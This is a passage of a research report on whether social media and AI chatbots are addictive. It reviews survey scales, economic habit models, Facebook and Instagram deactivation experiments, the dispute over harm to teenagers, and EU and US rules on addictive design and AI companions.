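An experiment with 824 other Instagram users tested whether the addiction label does any harm. One group reflected on their own addiction to the app before answering questions about their use, while the rest only answered the questions. Those who had reflected felt less in control and blamed both themselves and Instagram more. Someone who thinks they are addicted may well give up on small remedies such as turning off notifications, but the experiment did not measure what people did afterwards.

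The survey participants were 44 years old on average. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Natalia Martín-María says that the study needs repeating with people aged 12 to 30, who tend to use such platforms most. Surveys of adolescents give higher figures. *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* puts problematic social media use at about one in ten, though this figure also comes from questionnaires.

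### Are ordinary habits becoming disorders?

Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015), in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, warned that the usual research methods could produce an unlimited list of new addictions. Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, explain how. Researchers notice that some people do something a lot and assume it is an addiction. They then rewrite the symptoms of drug addiction as a questionnaire about the new activity. Finally, they check whether high scorers share risk factors with drug users, such as impulsivity, and treat a match as confirmation. Researchers have applied this approach to taking selfies, being in love and studying.

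*Argentine tango* (Targhetta, Nalpas and Perney, 2013) surveyed 1,129 tango dancers and found that 45.1 per cent were dependent on tango by one set of criteria and 6.9 per cent by another. A more recent study claimed to validate a scale for addiction to mukbang, videos of people eating huge meals. Flayelle and colleagues point out that 43 per cent of its participants did not watch such videos daily, and another 42 per cent watched for less than an hour a day.

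The criteria for drug addiction that apply least well to phones and games are those most typical of drugs, such as tolerance. Tolerance to heroin means that the body needs a larger dose for the same effect, but a questionnaire about phones can measure it as a wish for the latest model. Someone who spends more and more time on a game may simply be getting good at it. A large international panel of experts on gaming agreed that loss of control, conflict with the rest of life and continuing despite harm are useful for diagnosis, but saw little clinical value in tolerance or gaming to escape a bad mood. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about two of the six items on the Bergen scale.

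Calling heavy use an addiction can also misdirect treatment. Flayelle and colleagues describe a young woman who seemed addicted to her phone and whose work and relationships were suffering. She kept trying to reach her boyfriend for reassurance whenever she felt distressed. Therapy for her insecurity was more likely to help than a programme to reduce her phone use.

Clinicians reply that some people are seriously ill and need a diagnosis to get help. According to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, most clinically oriented psychiatrists and psychologists supported the new gaming diagnosis, while the opposition came mainly from media psychologists, who thought the evidence too weak. Esther Rincón, a researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says practitioners are seeing very serious cases involving social media, with school failure and family conflict among children and adolescents. She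 says patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram, but usually come with something else, such as anxiety or depression, and the heavy use emerges later.

*Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 such patients at two Chinese hospitals. They were 12 to 19 years old and used social media for about 50 hours a week. Psychiatrists interviewed them and their families, and checked the phone's usage records when parent and child disagreed about hours. The psychiatrists rated 15 patients as severely ill and the rest as moderately or markedly ill. The patients were about as impaired as a matching group with gaming disorder. The study excluded anyone with another current psychiatric disorder, so undiagnosed major depression is unlikely to explain the impairment.

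Those interviews strongly suggest that some people have a disorder of this kind, but the study can't show how common it is or whether the apps caused it. In the healthy comparison group of 81 regular social media users, 22 also reported loss of control.

The study's figures also help to explain why surveys find so many addicts. Judged against the ICD-11 diagnosis, the DSM's nine criteria correctly identified 97.5 per cent of the patients but wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the other teenagers. If 2 per cent of teenagers have the disorder, an equally accurate survey of 1,000 would flag about 20 who have it and 78 who don't, and so report a prevalence of nearly 10 per cent. A six-item questionnaire is probably less accurate than an interview with a psychiatrist.

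The two camps disagree more about how to interpret surveys than about which patients have an addiction. Flayelle and colleagues would also diagnose a behavioural addiction when there is persistent harm and real interference with daily life, but they reject inferring one from a resemblance to drug use. Some cases that look severe may also pass without treatment, since *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary.

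### How economists separate habit from loss of control

Economists use "addictive" for something milder. In the theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, a good is addictive if using it in the past makes a person want more of it now. The model keeps track of a stock *S* of past use, which grows with each day's consumption *C* and fades at a rate *δ*:

next *S* = (1 − *δ*)*S* + *C*

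Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, use a standard formula for the benefit a person gets:

benefit = *aC* − ½*bC*² + *wCS*

Here *a* is the appeal of the first minutes, *b* is how quickly the person has had enough, and *w* is how much past use increases the appeal of present use. If *w* is zero, the person is not addicted in the economist's sense.

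Suppose someone watches videos until another hour would be worth no more to them than an hour of something else, which is worth *k*. They will watch for (*a* − *k* + *wS*)/*b* hours a day. With invented values of *a* − *k* = 1, *b* = 1, *w* = 0.25 and *δ* = 0.5, a newcomer watches for one hour on the first day, 1.25 on the second and about 1.44 on the third, and eventually settles at two hours a day. If somebody pays them to stop for a week, the stock almost disappears, so they start again at about an hour a day and climb back towards two.

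The viewer in this example ignores the future. Becker and Murphy instead assume that people foresee how today's use will affect what they want tomorrow and take this into account, so they may form a habit knowingly and have nothing to regret. The same equations would also describe a person who comes to love the cello. Rising demand alone is therefore not evidence of harm. To demonstrate a problem, an economist has to show that people use more than they planned or wanted to.

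Allcott, Gentzkow and Song separated the two in *Digital Addiction* (2022). About 2,000 American adults installed a phone app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers paid a randomly chosen group to cut down for three weeks. They also gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting their own daily time limits.

The payment tested whether use was habitual. People who received it cut their use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. Their use was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after it ended, and by 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that. If past use did not affect present use, the reduction should have ended with the payment. The limits tested for self-control problems, because someone who uses an app only as much as they want to has no reason to restrict themselves. People who could set limits cut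 their use by 22 minutes a day, or about 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

The researchers put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or about 47 minutes a day for someone who spends two and a half hours on these apps. This estimate depends on the model as well as the data. It is larger than the effect of the limits because the model allows for people who underestimate their self-control problems and so restrict themselves too little. The participants were also volunteers who agreed to install a tracking app, and the experiment ran in 2020, when the pandemic was keeping many people at home. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that ordinary users, not only patients, spend more time on these products than they would choose to. It also implies that about two thirds of use has other causes.

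Xu and colleagues looked for a similar build-up in the records of two Chinese short-video services. They scored a viewer's liking for each video by adding the estimated chance of a click to the fraction of the video watched, and used the time already spent in that session as the stock. *w* was above zero for both services. Engagement rose for the first 6.7 minutes of a session on one service and the first 4.9 minutes on the other, then fell as people tired. Records from a shopping site showed almost no such pattern.

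The researchers call this addiction and compare it to substance abuse, but that goes well beyond their data, because they measure benefit only by engagement. The stock resets to zero after any break of more than an hour, whereas the habits in the American experiment lasted for weeks. Viewers who happen to get good videos also stay longer, which alone would make the later minutes of a session look more engaging.

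Their simulation is more useful. When they reordered the videos to mix the categories more evenly, simulated viewers reached their peak after about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and *w* became negative. The paper recommends such mixing for teenagers. It also suggests that companies could use the same simulator to keep adults coming back without burning them out.

### Scales for dependence on chatbots

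Research on chatbot dependence is following the pattern that Billieux and colleagues described. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which was used in the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, adapts symptoms of addiction such as preoccupation and loss of control. It therefore measures more than frequency of use, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is dependent in any sense that matters. For example, a programmer may feel anxious when ChatGPT is down because of a craving or because of a deadline, and a question about distress when the service is unavailable will count both.

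A good test of an AI dependence scale would check whether, among people who use chatbots for the same number of hours, those with higher scores go on to do worse at work or with their friends. Huang and colleagues (2024) have come closest so far, surveying 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. They classed 17 per cent as dependent on AI in the first survey and 24 per cent in the second. Adolescents with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent later, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. So the scale seems to identify unhappy teenagers who turn to AI, often for escape or company, rather than a condition that makes them unhappy.

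Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux argued in 2025 that nobody had shown consequences of ChatGPT use severe enough to call an addiction. They were writing about ChatGPT in general, and companion apps may be different. The attachment trials found that people can grow sadder at the prospect of losing a chatbot while liking it less, but this is much less severe than a year of impaired functioning. Clinical interviews with heavy users of companion apps, like those Xie and colleagues held with social media patients, would be more informative than another questionnaire.

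### Three groups of heavy users

Much of the argument about addiction comes from treating heavy users as one group, when there seem to be at least three. One is a small clinical minority who have lost control and are suffering serious harm. For adults on Instagram, the 2 per cent in Anderson and Wood's survey is probably closer to an upper limit, because those people had symptoms but no diagnosis. The share among teenagers could be higher. People in this group need treatment whether or not the product made them ill.

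A much larger group use these products more than they intend to, without being ill. Many people who call themselves addicted probably belong to this group. In *Exploring the psychological dynamics of intensive smartphone use among university students*, one student says she is addicted because her phone takes up a huge part of her life, and another because she constantly worries about keeping it charged. Neither description would meet the ICD-11 criteria. But the time-limit experiment suggests that many such people would cut down if they had an easy way to. Their use is a better test of whether products exploit ordinary motivations than patients' experience is.

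Some heavy users are content with their social media use, though they spend as long on it as people with problematic use. *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic* (Zsila, Bognár and Shabahang, 2026) reports a survey of 807 people representative of Hungarian adults. After allowing for age, loneliness and other factors, it found practically no correlation (0.02) between self-reported time on social media and symptoms of problematic use. Depression, anxiety and stress were associated with the symptoms but not with the hours. People are poor at estimating their screen time, which may have hidden a weak link, and a single survey can't rule out slow harm that users haven't noticed.

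## Are whole populations worse off?

Researchers have tested whether social media makes ordinary users worse off by paying some of them to stop using it and comparing them with people who carried on. In the largest experiments, people felt slightly better without Facebook. It is harder to say what would happen if everybody stopped, because someone who quits on their own still lives among people who use social media.

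### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. In a sample of 1,637 people, deactivation raised an index of wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations. People without Facebook saw more of their family and friends, but they also watched more television alone and knew less about the news. Many still used Facebook less after the payments ended. Yet Sunstein (2026) points out in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* that participants still wanted a significant sum to give it up for another month, even after a happier month without it.

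*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger study, conducted before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest got $25 for staying off for only the first week, so everyone saw themselves as part of a deactivation study. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks.

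| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| New position of a person who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Reduction in use of the app, in minutes a day | 37 | 20 |
| Reduction in use of all phone apps, in minutes a day | 9 | No clear change |

The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested.

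About three quarters of the time people stopped spending on Facebook went to other apps, as did all the time they stopped spending on Instagram. The study therefore mostly compares these two platforms with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, rather than with time off the phone. If the other apps affect people in much the same way, the study understates the combined effect of feeds.

Fewer than 1 per cent of the people invited completed the experiment, and those who did may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not correct for. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

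### What a small effect means across millions

An effect of 0.06 standard deviations is hardly noticeable for one person. The average effect across both platforms and all three emotions was equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Allcott and colleagues note that psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times as much.

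The same effect can matter a lot in a large population. Suppose emotional state follows a normal distribution and the lowest 10 per cent are in serious difficulty. If a product lowered everyone's state by 0.06 standard deviations, 11.1 per cent would fall below the same line. Among 100 million users, that is about 1.1 million more people in difficulty. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* describes a similar argument about an effect of 0.09, which many scholars would call trivial.

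Multiplying by millions also multiplies the uncertainty. The margin of error for Facebook runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations, or 0.5 to 1.7 million people in this example. The calculation also assumes that everyone is affected equally. An average of 0.06 could instead mean that 6 per cent of users lose a full standard deviation and the rest lose nothing, in which case 6 million people would be seriously harmed.

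The study provides only weak evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger adults. Leaving Instagram helped women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so another study would need to confirm them. People who were unhappier at the start did not clearly gain more than others, which is slight evidence against the idea that a fragile minority suffers all the harm.

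### Why reviews of social media breaks disagree

Reviews that pool smaller trials have conflicting results. A review of ten abstinence studies with 4,674 participants, reported in PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health*, found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. *The effects of social media restriction* pooled 32 articles covering 5,544 people, including trials in which people cut back rather than quit, and found an improvement of 0.17 standard deviations. According to *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing* (2025), breaks may need to last at least a week to help.

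The null result does not rule out a very small benefit. A simple trial with two equal groups would need about 8,700 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, nearly twice as many as the ten studies had combined.

The larger estimates are probably too high. Participants know whether they have given up social media, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better without it. Small trials also produce erratic results. Among the earlier experiments that Allcott and colleagues reviewed, the improvement was 0.02 standard deviations in one with 151 people and 0.47 in another with 140. The combined estimate from the seven experiments was 0.11, about twice the effect in the election study, which was far larger and better protected against the influence of participants' expectations.

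In 2020, Meta ran an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen, code-named Project Mercury. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes internal documents that American school districts quoted in a lawsuit. According to these documents, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the research and blamed the result on media coverage of the company, although one of its researchers insisted the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

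The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations, and the published extracts don't include effect sizes. The finding is believable because independent experiments found effects in the same direction, but it is better evidence of what Meta knew than of how much harm Facebook does.

### Products that users would pay to abolish

All these experiments removed individuals from a platform and left everyone else on it. They could therefore miss a collective trap, in which people use a product because others do, though many would prefer that nobody used it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, looked for such a trap among more than 1,000 American college students. They asked users of TikTok or Instagram to put a price on three situations, each lasting four weeks:

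1. The student deactivates their account while everyone else carries on.
2. The student deactivates after the researchers have asked all other participating students at the university to do the same.
3. All participating students at the university deactivate together, including the student answering.

In the last case, students could say either that they would need to be paid or that they would pay to make it happen.

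The method gave students a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student whose minimum was below the offer would receive the full offer for deactivating. A student willing to deactivate for $40 gained nothing by asking for $60, because asking for more would not raise the offer and could make her miss one of $50.

| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
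| Payment users needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users needed once others had been asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount non-users would pay for everyone to quit | $65 | $39 |

Setting the value of a campus without TikTok at zero puts the answers on one scale. The average TikTok user would pay $24 for everyone, including her, to quit, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would need $55 to quit alone, so being left out while the others use it is worth −24 − 55 = −$79. If the others had already quit, she would still need $39 to quit too, so having TikTok nearly to herself is worth about $39.

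| | Others use TikTok | Others have quit |
|---|---|---|
| She uses it | −$24 | $39 |
| She quits | −$79 | $0 |

Each student is better off using TikTok, whatever the others do. But when they all use it, each ends up $24 worse off than if nobody did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The usual way to value TikTok is to add up what each student would need to be paid to quit alone. For 1,000 such students, that gives a value of $55,000 over four weeks, even though together they are $24,000 worse off than they would be with no TikTok on campus.

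Weak self-control may account for about a third of social media use, but the trap does not depend on it. A student with perfect self-control would still choose a loss of $24 over a loss of $79. In *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later summary of the research, Bursztyn and colleagues report that fear of missing out was the most common reason students gave for using a platform they wished would disappear. They ran the same experiment on map apps, where being left out should matter less, and found that users valued the apps' existence.

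### How far to trust the students' answers

Bursztyn and colleagues promised to carry out a mass deactivation of TikTok or Instagram only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university. They never came close, so no mass deactivation took place. They acknowledge that their wording may have bordered on deception. Students in the Instagram experiment thought, on average, that there was a 45 per cent chance it would go ahead. Those who thought it more likely did not value the platform more highly, which is reassuring. But any one student had very little chance of making the decision for a whole campus, so the incentive to answer honestly was much weaker for the question that mattered most.

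Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and people who love an app have more reason to refuse. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who took part. So the trap seems to extend beyond the volunteers, but it probably affects a smaller share of users than the headline figures suggest.

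The answers are also inconsistent about which platform is worse. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on its existence, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46 and 57 per cent. The median Instagram user valued its existence at $10, so the negative average comes from a minority with strongly negative valuations. These results are good evidence that many students feel trapped, but not a reliable measure of how many.

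Someone may also pay to remove TikTok because they disapprove of how other people spend their time, rather than because they feel left out. The map comparison cannot fully rule this out, since hardly anyone disapproves of maps. Removing one app also might not give students what they want. If they moved to a similar feed, as most people in the election study did with their spare minutes, they could soon face the same choice there.

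### The dispute over teenagers

The fiercest argument about population harm concerns adolescents. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that social media seriously harms them. The researchers Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski think the evidence for this is much weaker than Haidt and Twenge claim. The two sides disagree about whether the platforms are safe for teenagers now, and about whether social media caused the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s.

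Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, make the fullest case against the platforms. Some of their best evidence concerns direct harms such as sexual approaches and bullying. In an internal Instagram survey, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week. This is strong evidence that the platform was unsafe for many of them, whether or not using it is statistically linked to depression. But much of the danger comes from letting strangers contact children, which a platform could do without optimising for engagement.

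In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for five or more hours a day were about twice as likely to meet criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. Twenge's chapter in the World Happiness Report (2026) uses a survey of more than 270,000 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 47 countries. Girls who used social media for less than an hour a day were the most satisfied with their lives, and satisfaction fell as hours rose. Among boys, the pattern appeared only in Western Europe and English-speaking countries.

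Orben and Przybylski reported in 2019 that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing. Haidt and Rausch reply that such studies understate the harm by mixing girls with boys, social media with other screens, and depression with general wellbeing. They cite a review of 226 studies that found correlations with social media use of 0.01 for overall wellbeing, 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in anxiety. The heaviest users could still have double the risk, because most differences in teenagers' mental health have other causes. Haidt and Rausch have the stronger argument on this point, because it is reasonable to separate out depression and anxiety if those are the harms at issue.

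As Odgers has argued, a correlation of any size could still arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Haidt's side has responded in After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, which examines whether use predicts later depression or the reverse. Following the same people over time may not settle the question. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, including methods that track people over time, the results differed unpredictably from the experimental ones and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a problem for anyone who uses correlations to show harm or to dismiss it.

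The sceptics' strongest evidence on the historical trend comes from international comparisons. The World Happiness Report finds that Western Europe and the group made up of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand are the only regions where young people's wellbeing has fallen since 2006–2010 both in absolute terms and relative to adults. Social media is about equally common elsewhere. The report nevertheless concludes that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. It also finds that, for girls in the UK and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging at school is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as the gain from moving from high to low social media use.

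The two sides also disagree about standards of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide as a civil jury would, on whether harm is more likely than not, because delaying children's access has minor downsides and ignoring real harm could have serious ones. The blog Replication Index objects that they have cast themselves as prosecutors and lowered the standard of proof. If the downsides are as unequal as Haidt and Rausch think, caution could be sensible even when harm is less likely than not, but that would not be evidence that the harm is real. Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) complain of "overconfident, unevidenced claims" in popular books and media.

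Expert reports have not resolved whether whole populations are worse off. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on adolescents and found that less than 1 per cent of the reports' sources overlapped (*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, 2026).

The randomised trials are of limited help because they have mostly tested adults. The election study excluded people under 18, and participants in the review of 32 articles were 23 on average. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, a measure of emotional state worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022. The effect of leaving Instagram in that age group was about 17 per cent as large as this decline. Allcott and colleagues warn against reading this as Instagram's share of the decline, since one person giving up an app for five weeks is very different from everyone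 acquiring it over 15 years.

### What changes when everyone uses the same product

The best evidence on whole communities comes from 2004 and 2005, when Facebook opened to American colleges one after another. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin compared colleges that already had Facebook with those that did not yet have it. Allcott and colleagues report that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40 per cent more than the benefit to individual users of leaving Facebook in 2020. One would expect a larger effect if other people's use also does harm. However, the students and the 2020 users differed in age, and Facebook had no news feed when it reached the colleges, so its ranking system cannot explain the early result.

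More recent European data also suggest that other people's use matters. A chapter of the World Happiness Report used differences in local internet speed to estimate the effect of internet use in 30 countries. It found that going online was good for people whose peers made little use of social media, but increasingly harmful as that use spread. The study covers internet use in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of feeds.

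Whole populations could become worse off if better entertainment at home leaves people with less company. Suppose five friends each independently have a 50 per cent chance of going to the same café on a given evening. Someone who goes has a 94 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other four. If better entertainment at home lowers everyone's probability of going to 30 per cent, that chance falls to 76 per cent, even for a friend who doesn't own a phone. Persuading one of the others to go out as often as before would raise it only to 83 per cent. As fewer people go out, staying in also becomes normal, so an invitation to the café may start to feel like an imposition.

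Lost sleep can spread in a similar way if friends expect replies at midnight. Haidt and Rausch cite a survey in which half of American teenage girls said that social media hurt their sleep. The experiments only partly support the idea that feeds replace time with friends. People who left Facebook in 2018 saw more of their friends, but those who left Instagram in 2020 used other apps instead. Platforms also help friends arrange to meet, and a community that gave them up would lose that help. Bans for under-16s, which remove many teenagers at once, could test these effects better than paying individuals to leave.

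Another risk is that a few companies rank the feeds of billions of people, so one badly chosen ranking weight can push hundreds of millions of them in the same direction. If a thousand local newspapers each misjudged what was good for their readers, some of the mistakes would offset one another. Concentration doesn't make a mistake more likely, and a single correction can reach just as many people. But users have fewer unaffected neighbours to compare themselves with, which makes a slow decline harder to notice.

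There is still little population data on AI companions. OpenAI's estimate of how many ChatGPT users are emotionally attached doesn't show whether those people are worse off, and the Character.AI surveys covered only people who had already chosen the app. The month-long British trial came closer to testing the general population, but it mainly compared warm chatbots with cold ones.

A companion chatbot is also less likely than a social network to create a collective trap, because people aren't left out when a friend talks to a machine. It could still reduce the company available to others. If a lonely student confides in a chatbot instead of a neighbour, the neighbour may also miss out on a friendship, and a survey of chatbot users would not include the neighbour.

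## What do regulators and courts now require?

Governments have acted before researchers agree on how much harm these products do to whole populations, and most of their rules don't depend on the answer. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses whether a company has dealt with a foreseeable risk. An American jury decides whether a company harmed a particular person or broke a particular law.

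The measures differ mainly in what they target. Some cover how a feed ranks videos, and others cover addictive design features, meaning features such as autoplay or endless scrolling that regulators say encourage compulsive use. The most ambitious measures are still proposals.

| Measure | Target | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU cases against TikTok and Meta | Addictive design features and, at TikTok, ranking by viewing time | Preliminary findings |
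| EU KIDS Act | Minors' use of social media, feeds and chatbots | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative interfaces and addictive design features, for all ages | Proposed in November 2026 |
| China's companion rules | Chatbots that imitate a person and engage users emotionally | In force since July 2026 |
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots' disclosures, breaks and suicide protocols | In force since January 2026 |
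| New York's companion law | Companion chatbots' disclosures and suicide protocols | In force since November 2025 |
| Los Angeles verdict | Harm to one user of Instagram and YouTube | $6 million award, under appeal |

### The EU's cases against TikTok and Meta

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had done neither properly. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the features at issue, which are infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system. Officials argue that constantly "rewarding" people with new videos puts their brains into "autopilot mode" and may reduce their self-control.

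The Commission objected that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's existing remedies weak, because users can easily dismiss the time reminders and parents need time and skill to set up the controls. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender.

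Frequent opening and late-night viewing are signs of engagement, but they don't show whether a user is compulsive or contented. However, the Commission only has to show that TikTok failed to investigate a risk suggested by its own data, not that any particular user is compulsive. TikTok could have investigated by asking late-night viewers whether they would rather have been asleep.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them. The fine could reach 6 per cent of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped to take in up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

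In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. Meta must change key features or risk a fine that could reach billions of euros, according to NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026).

A further finding against TikTok, on 6 November 2026, concerned the ranking system itself. Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, investigators analysed about 20,000 videos. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. They argued that a video that is harmless by itself can do damage when a young or vulnerable person sees hundreds like it. They also found that TikTok's methods of varying the feed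 were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what people say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). A feed that ignored viewing time could no longer favour the shouting video over the brake video just because people watch it for longer. Using stated preferences would not prevent every rabbit hole, however, because a teenager can ask for weight-loss videos, and what people say they want can be as misleading as what they watch.

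TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond to them before the Commission decides. The Commission had not yet announced a final decision on any of its three sets of findings against the company that year.

The dispute over repetition extends to the United States. In August, senators demanded answers from TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which said Nasca was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users from whom TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Withholding a change from some users is the best way to find out whether it works, and Netflix did the same with improvements to its recommender. But this is much harder to justify when the change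 is a safety measure and the group includes children.

### The KIDS Act and emotional dependency

The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would set a minimum age for social media and stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired the limit on engagement signals.

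The rule's effect depends heavily on the word "solely". Suppose a platform ranks videos by minutes watched plus a weight *w* times the next-day rating, as in the report's opening example. With *w* at 0.01, the shouting video scores 9.03 and the brake video 5.08. The platform no longer relies solely on engagement, but the order stays the same. To have much effect, the rule would need a minimum weight for other signals or a test of what the feed shows.

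The proposal also covers chatbots. In a briefing for the European Parliament, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions, although its laws on AI, platforms and data protection might apply to them. Parliament had already called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions and social media, or 13 with parental consent, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The Commission chose to regulate how chatbots behave towards minors. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*.

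Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes what Article 14 of the proposal would require. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest firms would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. A social network or game that contains a chatbot could not switch it on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it.

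It makes sense for rules on AI companions to cover general chatbots, given how children use them. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of 970 French children and teenagers, in which 14 per cent of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. A law that defines companions too narrowly can easily miss such conversations. An article in Tech Policy Press points out that an age limit on features designed for sexually explicit interaction could leave out ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, although people also use them for companionship.

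Roeingh's main objection is that nobody knows where attachment becomes dependency. A chatbot might tell a child that it missed them, promise always to be there and invite them to come back when they feel misunderstood. Each message may be harmless on its own, but after several months the child may rely on the chatbot instead of people. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A provider would have to predict these effects before release, although researchers still struggle to measure them in adults.

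Regulators could make the duty clearer by listing some behaviours that testers can check for in an afternoon without a theory of dependency, such as pleading with a child who says goodbye, claiming to suffer when alone or discouraging the child from seeing friends. A list would miss the slower effects of a warm and agreeable manner, so it could supplement the general duty but not replace it.

Roeingh also sees a gap in the proposal because Article 14 does not expressly cover training, which produces much of a chatbot's warmth and agreeableness. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since the duty applies to "system behaviours" as well as design features. A provider could hardly excuse a chatbot's possessiveness by saying that it came from training.

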